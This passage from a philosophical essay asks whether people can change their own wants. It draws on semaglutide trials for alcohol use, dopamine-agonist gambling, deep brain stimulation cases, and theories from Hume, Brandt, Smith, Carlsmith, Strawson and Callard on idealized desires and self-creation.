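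A longer trial gave larger doses to people who did want help. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 108 patients in Copenhagen who also had obesity. All of them were offered cognitive behavioural therapy. Half received semaglutide for 26 weeks, and the other half received a placebo. The patients wore blindfolds and listened to music during the injections so that they couldn't recognise the semaglutide pen by its click.

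At the start, patients drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with the placebo. Adjusted for each patient's starting level, the difference between the groups was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. A press release from the US National Institutes of Health, *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), reports these percentage points as percentages, which understates the relative fall. On a 30-point craving scale, scores fell by 9.2 with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo.

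The blindfolds can't have hidden the treatment from every patient, since 57% of the semaglutide group felt nauseous, against 7% of the placebo group. Patients who guessed that they were on the drug may have reported less craving for alcohol because they expected it. Blood tests are less open to this bias, and they showed that a substance that forms in the blood after drinking fell in the semaglutide group but not in the placebo group. This supports the view that the drug had an effect, and suggests that the placebo patients hadn't cut down as much as they reported.

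A third trial tested semaglutide tablets for eight weeks in 50 adults seeking treatment (CU Anschutz, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*, 2026). Heavy drinking days and everyday craving fell (Singh and Das, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, 2026), but the drug failed the trial's main test, which was whether it reduced craving provoked by alcohol cues in the laboratory. Other drugs in the same family have also had mixed results. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* reports that exenatide made no overall difference to drinking and dulaglutide reduced it by about 29%.

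Nobody is sure how semaglutide reduces drinking. In animals, drugs of this kind do so only if they act on receptors in the brain, and in patients exenatide reduced the response of the brain's reward areas to pictures of alcohol. But people might also drink less because they feel full, or because alcohol makes them feel sick. In the Copenhagen trial, those who lost more weight also cut down more on heavy drinking. But weight loss can't be the whole explanation, because the medical news service epocrates reports that the tablets affected drinking without it.

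These explanations imply changes at different depths. If people on the drug came to dislike alcohol because it made them ill, the drug would have changed a learned value, as a bad oyster does. If the drug imitates fullness, its effect would be closer to lowering κ, which represents the state of the body in Zhang and colleagues' formula. The learned value of a drink would stay the same, but people would want it less. The drug would then reach the hard-wired source of reward, but only by falsely signalling that the body has had enough, without changing the underlying rule.

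If the second explanation is right, the craving should return when the drug wears off. None of the trials shows whether it does. The Copenhagen researchers collected no data on drinking after treatment ended (AJMC, 2026), and Singh and Das know of no randomized trial that has shown a lasting benefit.

### Wants that arrive by accident

Drugs can also create wants. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that make dopamine, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors, to help them move. In 2005, Leann Dodd and colleagues described 11 such patients who had become compulsive gamblers. Seven began gambling within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose, and the other four stopped gambling when they came off the drug.

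Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. Among those taking a dopamine agonist, 17% had a problem with gambling, sex, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7% of the rest. The survey recorded patients at one moment and didn't assign the drugs at random, but together with cases in which the problem began and ended with the drug, it is strong evidence that the drugs were responsible. The patients had taken them to walk more easily, not to discover or change their motives.

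Implanted electrodes can have equally odd effects. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a Dutchman who had suffered from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Within six months, with the help of therapy, his symptoms were mild.

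Around that time he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio. He had never cared much about music, and for decades his favourites had been the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch songs. Now he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and for years played almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing, and ignored Cash until the stimulator was running again.

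This is a single case, and no one secretly switched the current off to test it, but the repeated reversals make coincidence unlikely. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have changed how his brain responds to rhythm and pitch, or that it may have made him more confident, so that he enjoyed music that suited his new self-image.

Whatever the mechanism, an electrode can't contain any information about Johnny Cash. Mr B. had to hear the song, just as Nora had to taste the cake. The stimulation seems to have changed what he found rewarding, and he acquired the specific taste for Cash through ordinary experience. His love of the Rolling Stones apparently survived, since it came back whenever the current stopped.

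Mantione had earlier described a woman with the same condition who, under similar stimulation, quit smoking and lost a lot of weight without effort. Her case looks more like a loss of "wanting", whereas Mr B.'s looks more like a gain in "liking".

It is easy to confuse wanting something with enjoying it. In 1972, Charles Moan and Robert Heath reported a notorious experiment in which they tried to make a gay man heterosexual by stimulating his brain while encouraging him to have sex with a woman. When he was given control of the switch, he pressed it up to 1,500 times in a session and protested when they took it away. Heath thought the current gave intense pleasure. Berridge has since questioned this, because the presses show only that the man wanted to press the button. By the experimenters' own account, he had sex with men again afterwards.

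### Changing a motive from the outside

These cases refute Premise 4, because people have changed motives they can't see, both on purpose and by accident. The drinkers in the first semaglutide trial craved alcohol less without trying to, and nobody asked them to work out why they drank.

Third-person self-knowledge can replace introspection here. Nora can't feel her brainstem respond to sugar, but she can read that people have circuits that do this and that semaglutide acts on them. If her doctor agrees, she can take the drug and see whether she still stops at the bakery. In the Copenhagen trial, 35% of those on semaglutide reported a loss of appetite, against 15% on the placebo, so the drug may well weaken her craving.

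Introspection still helps people discover and measure these effects. Doctors learned that these drugs might affect drinking because patients noticed that they no longer wanted a drink, and the trials measured craving by asking people about it. People can report their present feelings this way, but explaining the mechanism behind them takes scientific research.

Choosing a treatment may also take some knowledge of one's own motives. Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption* reports that the tablet trial's results may not apply to people who drink for relief rather than reward. A person could easily be wrong about which motive she has, but she could find out without relying on introspection, for instance by keeping a record of when she drinks or having someone measure how strongly she reacts to the sight of a bottle.

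A more serious difficulty is that outside knowledge is still crude. A trial shows what a drug does on average, but not what it will do to Nora. No one can yet direct a drug at a single want, either. The agonists helped people to walk but made some of them gamble, and the electrodes that calmed Mr B. also changed his taste in music. A drug that took away Nora's craving for cake might also take away some of her pleasure in supper with her family, which she never meant to change.

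Mr. B. was delighted with the result and called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version. He may have been right, given how ill he had been, but he made that judgement while the current was running through his brain. If the stimulation had also altered what he valued in himself, it would have changed his standard of revision, the deepest of the four levels, and his approval would be weaker evidence that the change was good. We can't tell from the case report whether it did. Before the operation he had asked for relief from his obsessions, and by that standard the treatment worked.

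## Would full reflection change what a person wants?

Someone who knew every relevant fact, had unlimited time and made no mistakes in reasoning might be a better judge than Mr. B. of what is worth wanting. Philosophers have disagreed for nearly three centuries about whether such a person would still want what she wanted before. More recently, some have doubted that there is a single answer to what she would end up wanting.

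### Hume and Williams on what reasoning can do

David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reasoning alone never gives anyone a desire. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." One kind of reasoning, he said, deals with relations between ideas, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to settle a debt, and without some such aim the total wouldn't move him to act. The other kind traces causes and effects. It can show a person how to get something, but this won't move her unless she already cares about the result. Hume inferred that reason can't oppose a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

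Hume's second argument was that a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false. He compared being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He concluded that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or leads a person to choose means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he learns that it isn't. But a preference that involves no such mistake isn't contrary to reason, and Hume thought this was true even of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

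If Hume is right, full reflection would remove only the wants that depend on mistakes, and Nora's craving for cake isn't one of them.

Many people feel that their reason opposes their desires. Hume's explanation was that some passions, such as the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. He later described what people popularly call reason as a calm passion that takes a distant view of things. On his account, when Nora walks past the bakery without going in, one desire has outweighed another. This is hard to test, because Hume admits that people know calm passions more by their effects than by feeling them, and someone who thinks reason stopped her can point to the same effects.

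Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), kept Hume's starting point but gave reflection a much larger role. He called everything that can motivate a person her "subjective motivational set", which includes loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things as well as desires. For Williams, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from this set. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in front of him, even if he thinks it is gin.

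Williams describes deliberation as more than finding means to ends. A person may also work out how to fit two aims into one week, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her or what would make for an entertaining evening. She may lose or gain a desire when she imagines concretely what its fulfilment would be like, so her motivational set can change a good deal over time.

Reflection can't change what a person wants in just any direction, though. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Accepting his family's claim would give him a new motive, but Williams argues that Owen couldn't reach it by reasoning, because by hypothesis none of his existing motives leads to it. Williams concludes that claims like the family's are very probably all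 false.

Someone who doesn't care about her health, and wouldn't start to after full deliberation, has no reason in Williams's sense to take her medicine. But he thinks we can rarely know this about anyone. We usually suspect that at some level the person wants to be well.

### The Kantian reply

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant held that knowing something is right gives a person a reason to do it, whatever she wants. Christine Korsgaard defended this position in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She accepts that a reason must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as they are rational. Rage, grief or exhaustion can stop people from taking even the obvious means to their own ends. Suppose a woman with toothache knows that a dentist could cure it, but is too frightened to go. She still has a reason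 to go, and it is irrational of her not to.

Korsgaard thinks the same could be true of moral principles. If reason requires people to follow certain principles regardless of their desires, a fully rational person would be moved by them, and her motivational set would have included the capacity for this all along. Kant's test is whether a person could will that everyone adopt her policy. A man who borrows money on a promise he means to break relies on lenders who trust promises, and who would stop trusting them if everyone did the same. If this test is a requirement of reason, full reflection could turn him against the plan even if none of his previous desires did.

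This is a good defence against Williams, because it shows that his conclusion depends on what he counts as sound deliberation. But it doesn't show that any such principle exists. The borrower can admit that his plan would fail if everyone copied it, then point out that not everyone will. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, and must therefore value other people's too. Critics have mostly doubted that valuing one's own humanity requires valuing everyone else's.

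Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, disagrees with Hume for a different reason. He thinks that desires never provide reasons, and that reasons come from the facts that make something worth achieving. These facts are also reasons to want it. For example, the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, and someone who didn't want to avoid it would be missing a reason they have.

If "no mistakes in reasoning" includes responding to such reasons, then a fully reflective person will want to avoid agony by definition. Hume could say that the same person, with the same knowledge, need not want to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists half a dozen accounts of the ideal conditions, from having no false beliefs to being perfectly virtuous. Philosophers who disagree about how much reflection would change people are often disagreeing about what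 counts as a mistake.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted a test that relied on psychology instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In Velleman's summary (*Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, 1988), a person undergoing this process uses logic, the accepted science of the day and publicly available evidence to bring to mind, repeatedly and vividly, every piece of information that might affect the desire. Murphy (1999) notes that this standard is less demanding than the perfect or full information that Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton required in similar theories.

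According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the outcome of the process. He therefore ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificial relaxation, which makes the process very different from a visit to a therapist. He applied it to things people want for their own sake, since everyone agrees that facts can change what people want as a means to something else.

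Brandt relied on the psychology of learning, including extinction. If someone acquired a desire because two things happened to occur together, reminding herself that they have no real connection should weaken it. An aversion learned by accident should therefore fail the test, while an innate appetite should pass because it never depended on a coincidence. Even if Nora pictures clogged arteries every morning for a year, sweetness will probably still taste good to her.

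Brandt's prediction about accidental learning is open to doubt. The psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce, and the sauce still disgusted him after he learned that stomach flu was to blame. Brandt could reply that Seligman hadn't completed the process, which requires vividly rehearsing a fact many times, not just knowing it. But extinguished responses often return in a new place or after a delay, so Brandt would also have to specify when and where a desire must be absent to count as extinguished.

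Brandt acknowledged that people learn some likings so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and accepted that these count as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it would also make rational the desires of a man who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family. The addict with what Zhang and colleagues called an irrational want might also pass Brandt's test, so passing it may show only that a desire is deeply embedded.

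Sennett suggests a third category of desires that are neither rational nor irrational. Facts would weaken irrational desires and create or strengthen rational ones, but would have no effect on this third kind. This seems to describe Nora's taste for sweetness better, since it didn't come from reasoning and doesn't conflict with it. Hume thought something similar about passions in general.

The test might also count too many desires as irrational. Most learned likings began with particular experiences, and a person might weaken any of them by dwelling on its origin. Brandt worried that this would make a liking for Christmas carols, and even affection for one's mother, irrational. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that "would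 actually" still refers to an imaginary situation, so Brandt has drawn no real distinction.

That seems too quick, since a vase that could break if dropped might in fact survive the fall. Brandt's reply also faces a problem because people differ in how easily they unlearn things. If two daughters knew the same facts about their mothers, the one whose affection was more fragile would count as irrational. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, adds that a belief may start as a prejudice and later gain good evidence. He thinks Brandt overlooked the possibility that a desire could improve its standing in a similar way.

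Sennett also asks why a desire's response to facts should reveal more about it than its response to drugs or conditioning. A drug that changes a belief interferes with the way people normally form beliefs, but nobody has shown that drugs interfere with desires in the same sense, or that vivid facts don't. If semaglutide and a year of mental pictures both reduced Nora's craving for cake, it isn't obvious that only the pictures would have shown her craving to be a mistake.

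Velleman objects that there are many ways to represent the same fact, and they can affect desire differently. Nora might learn what sugar does to the body from a table of figures, a photograph or a novel about a diabetic. The facts don't determine which of these to use. Geurts's *Goodness* describes experiments in which people rated the quality and taste of ground beef higher when the label said "75% lean" than when it said "25% fat". The difference shrank but didn't disappear after they tasted the beef.

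A careful person could notice that the two labels are equivalent and ignore the difference. Doing this with the table and the novel is harder, because nobody can say exactly how horrified a person should be by a given number. Nora could study every version, but she would still have to decide how long to spend on each.

### Wanting to want

In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. His addict craves a drugged daze but doesn't value it, and may hate himself for wanting it. In Lewis's theory, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible.

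Lewis's theory handles Sennett's alcoholic better than Brandt's does. The man's craving may persist even when he knows every fact, but if he fully imagines a life of drinking and wishes he didn't want it, that life isn't a value for him. It is hard to explain why the wish should have more authority than the craving, when both are desires. Some such wishes also have doubtful origins. Many people who tried to change their sexual orientation did so because other people disapproved of it. Fully imagining both lives might have removed their wish to change, but Lewis's theory doesn't guarantee that.

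In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she had all the relevant true beliefs, had no false ones and deliberated correctly. Deliberation includes trying to fit one's desires into a coherent, unified whole, somewhat as a scientist fits observations into a theory. Suppose a woman likes helping her neighbours, her colleagues and strangers on trains, but not foreigners. She might come to want to help people in general, and lose her reluctance to help foreigners because it doesn't fit with that broader desire.

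Smith's ideal self is an adviser, not a model to copy. In an example he takes from Gary Watson, a man who has just lost at squash wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. But the angry man would probably hit his opponent if he walked over, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Likewise, a fully rational Nora might be able to walk past the bakery every day, yet advise the actual Nora to take another street.

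Lewis accepted that different groups of people might have different values even after full reflection. Smith hoped that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Coherence alone seems unlikely to produce this agreement, since the woman on the train could also make her desires more unified by losing interest in all strangers. In *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, Hills denies that rational deliberation has to make desires systematically justifiable. There is no direct evidence about whether fully rational people would agree, because no one has observed any.

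### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Even if reflection led to a clear answer, a person might be unable to act on it. Harry Frankfurt called inabilities of this kind volitional necessities in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), citing Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. In a later essay, Frankfurt imagined a mother who concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she can't bring herself to do it, even though she has found no flaw in her reasoning.

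A mother who has decided to part with her child may be glad to discover that she can't. The unwilling addict is also unable to do what he has decided on, but he regards his craving as an enemy. Frankfurt thinks limits like the mother's help to make people who they are, and that a person without any such limits would have nothing to guide her choices.

Williams could say that the mother's deliberation was incomplete, because she didn't know how much she cared about keeping her child until she tried to give the child up. In that case, fuller reflection would have led her to a different decision. Frankfurt says she reflected well and her will set a limit. Her behavior would look the same on both accounts. Her approval of the limit also doesn't show that it is permanent. A bigot might be unable to sit down to dinner with people of another race and approve of that inability, then lose both the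 inability and the approval after a year of working with them.

### Several ideal selves

Muehlhauser and Helm considered idealized desires in their 2012 paper on machine ethics because they worried about a machine powerful enough to impose whatever goals its designers gave it. They reviewed research on the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and the neuroscience of choice, and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended theories of ideal preference as a promising basis for such a machine's goals, so that it would pursue what people would want under better conditions rather than what they want now.

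The research they reviewed is a good reason not to copy people's present wants, which can depend on things as trivial as an item's position in a row. But it also makes extrapolation harder. If the hard-wired, habitual and deliberative systems that Haas described put different values on a slice of cake, someone has to decide which value to extrapolate. Using only the deliberative system would discard Nora's craving, but it could also discard the mother's refusal to give up her child.

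In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that difficulties like this are general. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions rather than a utility function that could be left unchanged while they were given more knowledge. Idealizing is meant to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values, so there is no existing set to check the result against.

Full information would also require a mind very unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between microscopic machines. This version can't explain the appeal to him, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether the larger version has seen something precious or has stopped sharing his values. Loeb (1995)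 argues that full-information theories draw on two intuitions about value, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and that no single theory can satisfy both. Carlsmith's example shows how the two might conflict, since the larger version's advice appeals less to the person it is advising as its knowledge grows.

A more everyday case is a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns about the novel has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Idealizing her with the book and idealizing her without it both seem reasonable, but they produce opposite values.

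She could decide using her present views about reflection, but she may be torn about those too, or wrong. Her ideal self can't decide for her, because there are two versions of it: an egoist who will approve of having read the book, and an altruist who will approve of having left it alone. Any further process used to check the result would also need checking.

Carlsmith still thinks it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to eating bricks, because he is confident that hardly any plausible version of himself would do so. Different idealizations might agree about a great deal, and he allows that they might agree completely. Where they disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which of her possible selves to listen to. Someone with Smith's hopes could correctly reply that these disagreements are imaginary, though so far the same is true of the convergence.

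### The same facts in a different order

Even if everyone agreed about which facts to include, the order in which a person learns them could matter. Ana, a violinist, is deciding whether to tour with an orchestra or stay near her ageing parents. On a scale from 0 to 10, her desire to tour and her desire to stay both start at 5. She will learn, as vividly as possible, what it is like to play in the world's great concert halls and what her parents' last years would be like without her.

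Suppose each fact appeals to one of the two desires. If that desire is at least 4, the fact adds 3 to it and takes 3 from the other. Otherwise, Ana still fully understands the fact, but neither desire changes.

| Order | Tour / stay at the start | After the first fact | After the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert halls, then parents | 5 / 5 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
| Parents, then concert halls | 5 / 5 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |

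In the first row, learning about the concert halls reduces her desire to stay to 2, so the fact about her parents no longer affects her. In the second row, the opposite happens. Going over both facts again only raises the stronger desire to 10 and lowers the weaker one to 0. If she could somehow take in both facts at once, the changes would cancel out and leave her at 5 and 5, as undecided as before.

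The order of the facts matters here because a fact's effect depends on what Ana already wants. If each fact had a fixed effect, like adding 3 or subtracting 3, the order wouldn't change the result. Williams similarly describes deliberation as starting from a person's existing motives and changing them as it goes.

Perhaps an ideally reflective Ana would always care at least somewhat about her parents' loneliness. But someone would still have to say how much she ought to care, and Hume would deny that the facts can settle that. The false rejections in Vogel and colleagues' experiment are some evidence that earlier steps influence later preferences in real people. But the participants had ordinary memories and spent little time on each choice, so their results are only weak evidence about someone with unlimited time.

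Carlsmith thinks the order in which a mind learns things could affect what it ends up wanting, even if it eventually learned everything. If it does, Ana can't find the right order by asking which one she would approve of afterwards, because she would approve of whichever one she had followed.

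## Can any mind choose all of its own preferences?

Ana could choose the order by what she cares about now, before she has learned either fact. But she didn't choose those concerns. Suppose her parents raised her to value family, and a teacher gave her a love of the violin. To have chosen those concerns too, she would have needed an earlier standard to choose them by, and another standard to choose that one, and it is hard to see where she could stop.

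Galen Strawson argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that a mind trying to choose all of its own preferences could never finish, because each choice would depend on earlier preferences that it would also have to choose. His argument more plausibly applies to every possible mind than those in the previous sections, because its main version assumes nothing about brains, genes or introspection.

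### Strawson's regress

Suppose Nora takes a pill that really does remove her craving for cake. In one respect she is now the way she chose to be. Applied to her, Strawson's argument goes like this:

1. When Nora acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
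3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But she can make a reasoned choice about how to be only if she already has some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals. Here P1 is her concern for her health.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, she must have chosen P1 too.
6. To choose P1 she needed earlier principles, P2, and to choose those she needed P3, and so on.

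To choose all of her own preferences, a person would have to complete an infinite series of choices, which Strawson considers impossible. He also gives a more everyday version of the argument. Heredity and early experience first make people what they are. They may later try to change themselves, but how they try and how well they succeed depend on what they are already like. However many times someone has deliberately changed her character, influences outside her control led her to do it the first time.

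Strawson's conclusion concerns a very demanding kind of moral responsibility, one that would make it at least intelligible to say that someone justly deserved eternal torment in hell. Many philosophers think responsibility requires much less. Compatibilists, for instance, hold that a person can be responsible for an action even if causes outside her control made her who she is, so long as she wasn't acting under threat or compulsion. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that responsible people must have created themselves.

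No mind can have chosen, for reasons, all the standards by which it chooses. This conclusion is narrower, and it matters more for changing one's preferences. It needs only steps 4 and 6, so someone can accept it without having any view about blame. Kelsey (2008), in *Freedom and Forfeiture*, objects to step 1 by denying that reasons cause actions. The narrower conclusion holds even if Kelsey is right, because Nora needs a standard to make a reasoned choice whether or not that standard causes her to make it.

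Strawson says that people can change themselves in certain respects, and adds that North Americans tend to exaggerate this ability and Europeans perhaps to underestimate it.

A mind that had always existed might be an exception, because it could have chosen each of its standards by an earlier one, with no first standard. Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, doubts that this would clearly put such a mind in control, since an earlier standard would still have governed each choice. In any case, every person has a beginning, and so would every machine that anyone could build.

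### Replacing everything, one piece at a time

The narrower conclusion still allows a mind to replace all of its original preferences over several revisions. Suppose Leo has exactly three final goals: wealth, status and his father's approval. He can safely replace any of them, and he replaces all three, one at a time, judging each change by the two goals he is keeping.

| Leo gives up | Leo takes on | He judges the change by | He now wants |
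|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Good workmanship | Status, his father's approval | Workmanship, status, his father's approval |
| Status | Honesty | Workmanship, his father's approval | Workmanship, honesty, his father's approval |
| His father's approval | Helping clients | Workmanship, honesty | Workmanship, honesty, helping clients |

Leo makes the first change because careful lawyers win more respect than greedy ones, and because his father admires skilled work. Next he notices that chasing status makes him careless, and that his father values honesty and dislikes show-offs. Finally he realizes he has been hiding mistakes from his father and taking cases to impress him. He thinks he would be more honest, and do better work, if he cared about his clients instead.

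None of the lawyer's original preferences remains. But he took up workmanship for status and his father's approval, and he had chosen neither of those motives. If he had started out wanting comfort and adventure, he might never have become that sort of lawyer. He may now think that pleasing his father was a poor reason to change, and he can approve of the change for a better reason, such as the good it does his clients. But he has that better reason partly because he once wanted status and his father's approval.

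In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes a difficulty for a person with exactly three values, and it applies to Leo. Leo can ask whether someone who cared only about status and his father's approval should also care about wealth. But the answer doesn't tell him what to do, because he does care about wealth. To decide, he has to weigh all three. If the other two matter more to him, he can give up wealth, but then he is working out the consequences of what he already valued. Callard also points out that judging one ought to value something is different from valuing it, so Leo needs a means of making the change as well as a reason.

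A mind can question each of its preferences by relying on the others, but that doesn't mean it can question all of them at once. Similarly, any one of three babysitters can go out while the other two watch the baby, but they can't all go out together.

Leo could still replace all three preferences in one evening. Suppose a client promises him a fortune, a knighthood and his father's lasting admiration if he takes a drug that will give him three new ones. Leo has strong reasons to accept, but they all come from his old preferences. If he set those aside and tried to choose new preferences on their merits, he would have no standard for judging them. Klemick calls a self in this position a "bare self" and doubts that it could choose anything. Even if it could, there would be no reason to expect it to choose well.

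### Can preferences support one another?

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. *Ethics on Neurath's Boat* quotes a 1921 passage in which the sailors have to replace each beam as soon as they remove it, using the rest of the ship as support.

Philosophers often apply the image of Neurath's boat to people revising their values, and it suits Leo well. Callard warns against confusing it with the ship of Theseus, whose owners keep the ship the same by replacing each rotten plank with one of the same shape. Neurath's sailors are free to change the design, and could turn a rowboat into a warship with three banks of oars, or even an aeroplane, without setting foot on land.

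The image also suggests an objection to the regress. Strawson assumes that each principle must rest on an earlier one. Beliefs would face the same regress if each needed an earlier belief to justify it, and some philosophers answer that beliefs can justify one another. Perhaps preferences can justify one another too. Leo's pride in his work gives him a reason to be honest about his mistakes, and his honesty gives him a reason to do the work properly.

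Saying that Leo's preferences support one another is a reasonable way to justify them, though a fanatic's preferences may support one another just as well. It doesn't show that Leo chose them. Preferences can support one another all at once, but people make choices in order, and Leo must have had some preferences he hadn't chosen before he could choose any others.

Kelsey tries to avoid the regress with two simultaneous choices. Suppose Ana, who is equally drawn to touring and to staying with her parents, decides to tour. Kelsey would say that she has made two choices, to tour and to give up staying, and that each is a reason for the other. Neither then depends wholly on reasons she had beforehand, so there is no regress. But if Ana had decided to stay, her choices to stay and to give up touring would have explained each other just as well. Kelsey's account therefore doesn't explain why she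 made one pair of choices and not the other. Both options also appealed to her only because of desires she already had.

### Changes that nobody chose

If a reasoned choice always relies on an old standard, a mind could escape its old standards only by changing without a reason. Callard adapts Strawson's argument into a dilemma about whether such a change would be the mind's own doing. A woman might want to be a surgeon and hate discipline, then learn that surgeons need it. If she comes to value discipline because she cared more about surgery than she hated discipline, she is following her old values. If nothing in her old values favoured surgery, she could just as easily have given it up, so her new love of discipline is an accident and not a change she made to herself.

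The philosopher Robert Kane thinks chance can help people shape their own characters. He thinks this happens during inner struggles, such as a conflict between duty and desire, when nothing settles the outcome in advance. Strawson replies that someone who comes out of such a struggle with a better character is merely lucky. A mind could acquire a new preference by tossing a coin, and it could have good reasons for doing so. But it would have used its old standards to decide to toss the coin, and it wouldn't have chosen the result.

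Changes from outside can be just as large, as they were for Mr. B. and the Parkinson's patients who began to gamble. These people didn't need a standard to change their preferences, because they weren't choosing the change.

A designer could build an agent that stores its preferences separately from its memory and planning, and changes them only when its existing preferences favour the change. Human minds have no such separate store. Someone thinking about what to value may reach a different conclusion if she is hungry or tired, or has just remembered a happy evening, so her second-order preferences are only one of many influences on what she comes to value.

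In one way, this leaves people less confined than the agent with the separate store, since they can end up with preferences they would have rejected based on their old ones. But that doesn't mean they chose the new preferences. If Nora becomes a little less generous whenever she skips lunch, she hasn't chosen to value generosity less.

### More than one kind of self-creation

A person can still choose some of her influences, knowing roughly what they may do to her. Klemick thinks this indirect control is part of a modest kind of self-creation, which he contrasts with the total kind that Strawson shows to be impossible. A person's concerns lead her to act, and her actions strengthen or weaken those concerns. A man who joins a choir to make friends may find after two years of rehearsals that he loves the music.

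People can also change what they value by trying to put it into words. Klemick follows the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thinks that a person's deepest values are often the least clear to her. When she describes them, she tries to be faithful to something she already cares about, but the description makes it more definite and so partly changes it.

Klemick argues that modest self-creation is better than total self-creation. Suppose a bare self knew that spouses ought to be loyal and decided to get married. With no affection for anyone, it would have to calculate whose life its loyalty would improve most. Klemick thinks a marriage should rest instead on love for a particular person, which develops through circumstances people didn't plan.

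This is a good reason not to envy the bare self, but it doesn't stop the regress. Klemick says that if a person's actions depend on earlier concerns, earlier actions also shaped those concerns. But a small child's first actions come from wants she never chose.

Klemick also considers giving the bare self some moral reasons that bind every rational mind, much as Kant proposed. Such reasons would give any mind, whatever its history, a standard for criticizing its desires. But no mind would have chosen that standard, and it would leave many questions open, such as whether to become a nurse or a carpenter.

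Callard offers a different reply, based on people who work to acquire a value they only dimly understand, which she calls aspiration. In Callard's example, a student who gets little from classical music suspects that there is more in it than she can hear. She arranges to meet a friend at the concert hall so that she won't go to a film instead, and pinches herself to stay awake. She can't work out exactly what she is looking for from her present values, but she isn't acting on a whim either.

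Strawson's dilemma seems to leave the student only those two possibilities, because it assumes that her earlier self must supply the standard for her later one. Callard thinks instead that the right standard for judging the student's efforts belongs to the music lover she is trying to become. The student's present desires and beliefs, not her future self, cause those efforts, but whether those desires and beliefs were good ones depends on the understanding she will have later.

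Callard convincingly describes how people learn to love difficult things, though the description may not need so elaborate a theory. The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* accepts that aspiration is real but finds her account of it "more baffling than enlightening". It objects that her learners respect what they are pursuing without wanting to do it. A student who already enjoys some music and would like to enjoy more of it has an ordinary reason to keep listening.

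A greater difficulty is that a person has several possible later selves. Carlsmith's altruist has two, depending on whether she reads the novel, and each would approve of the choice that produced it. She still needs a way to decide which one to look up to.

Callard also allows that outside events may explain the earliest stages of a new passion. Someone who happens to move to Osaka, for example, may become curious about food because the cooking there is so good. If she then spends years developing that curiosity, Callard has a strong case for calling the resulting love of food her own achievement. But that person didn't choose to be someone who would find the cooking interesting.

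### Without hard-wiring or hidden motives

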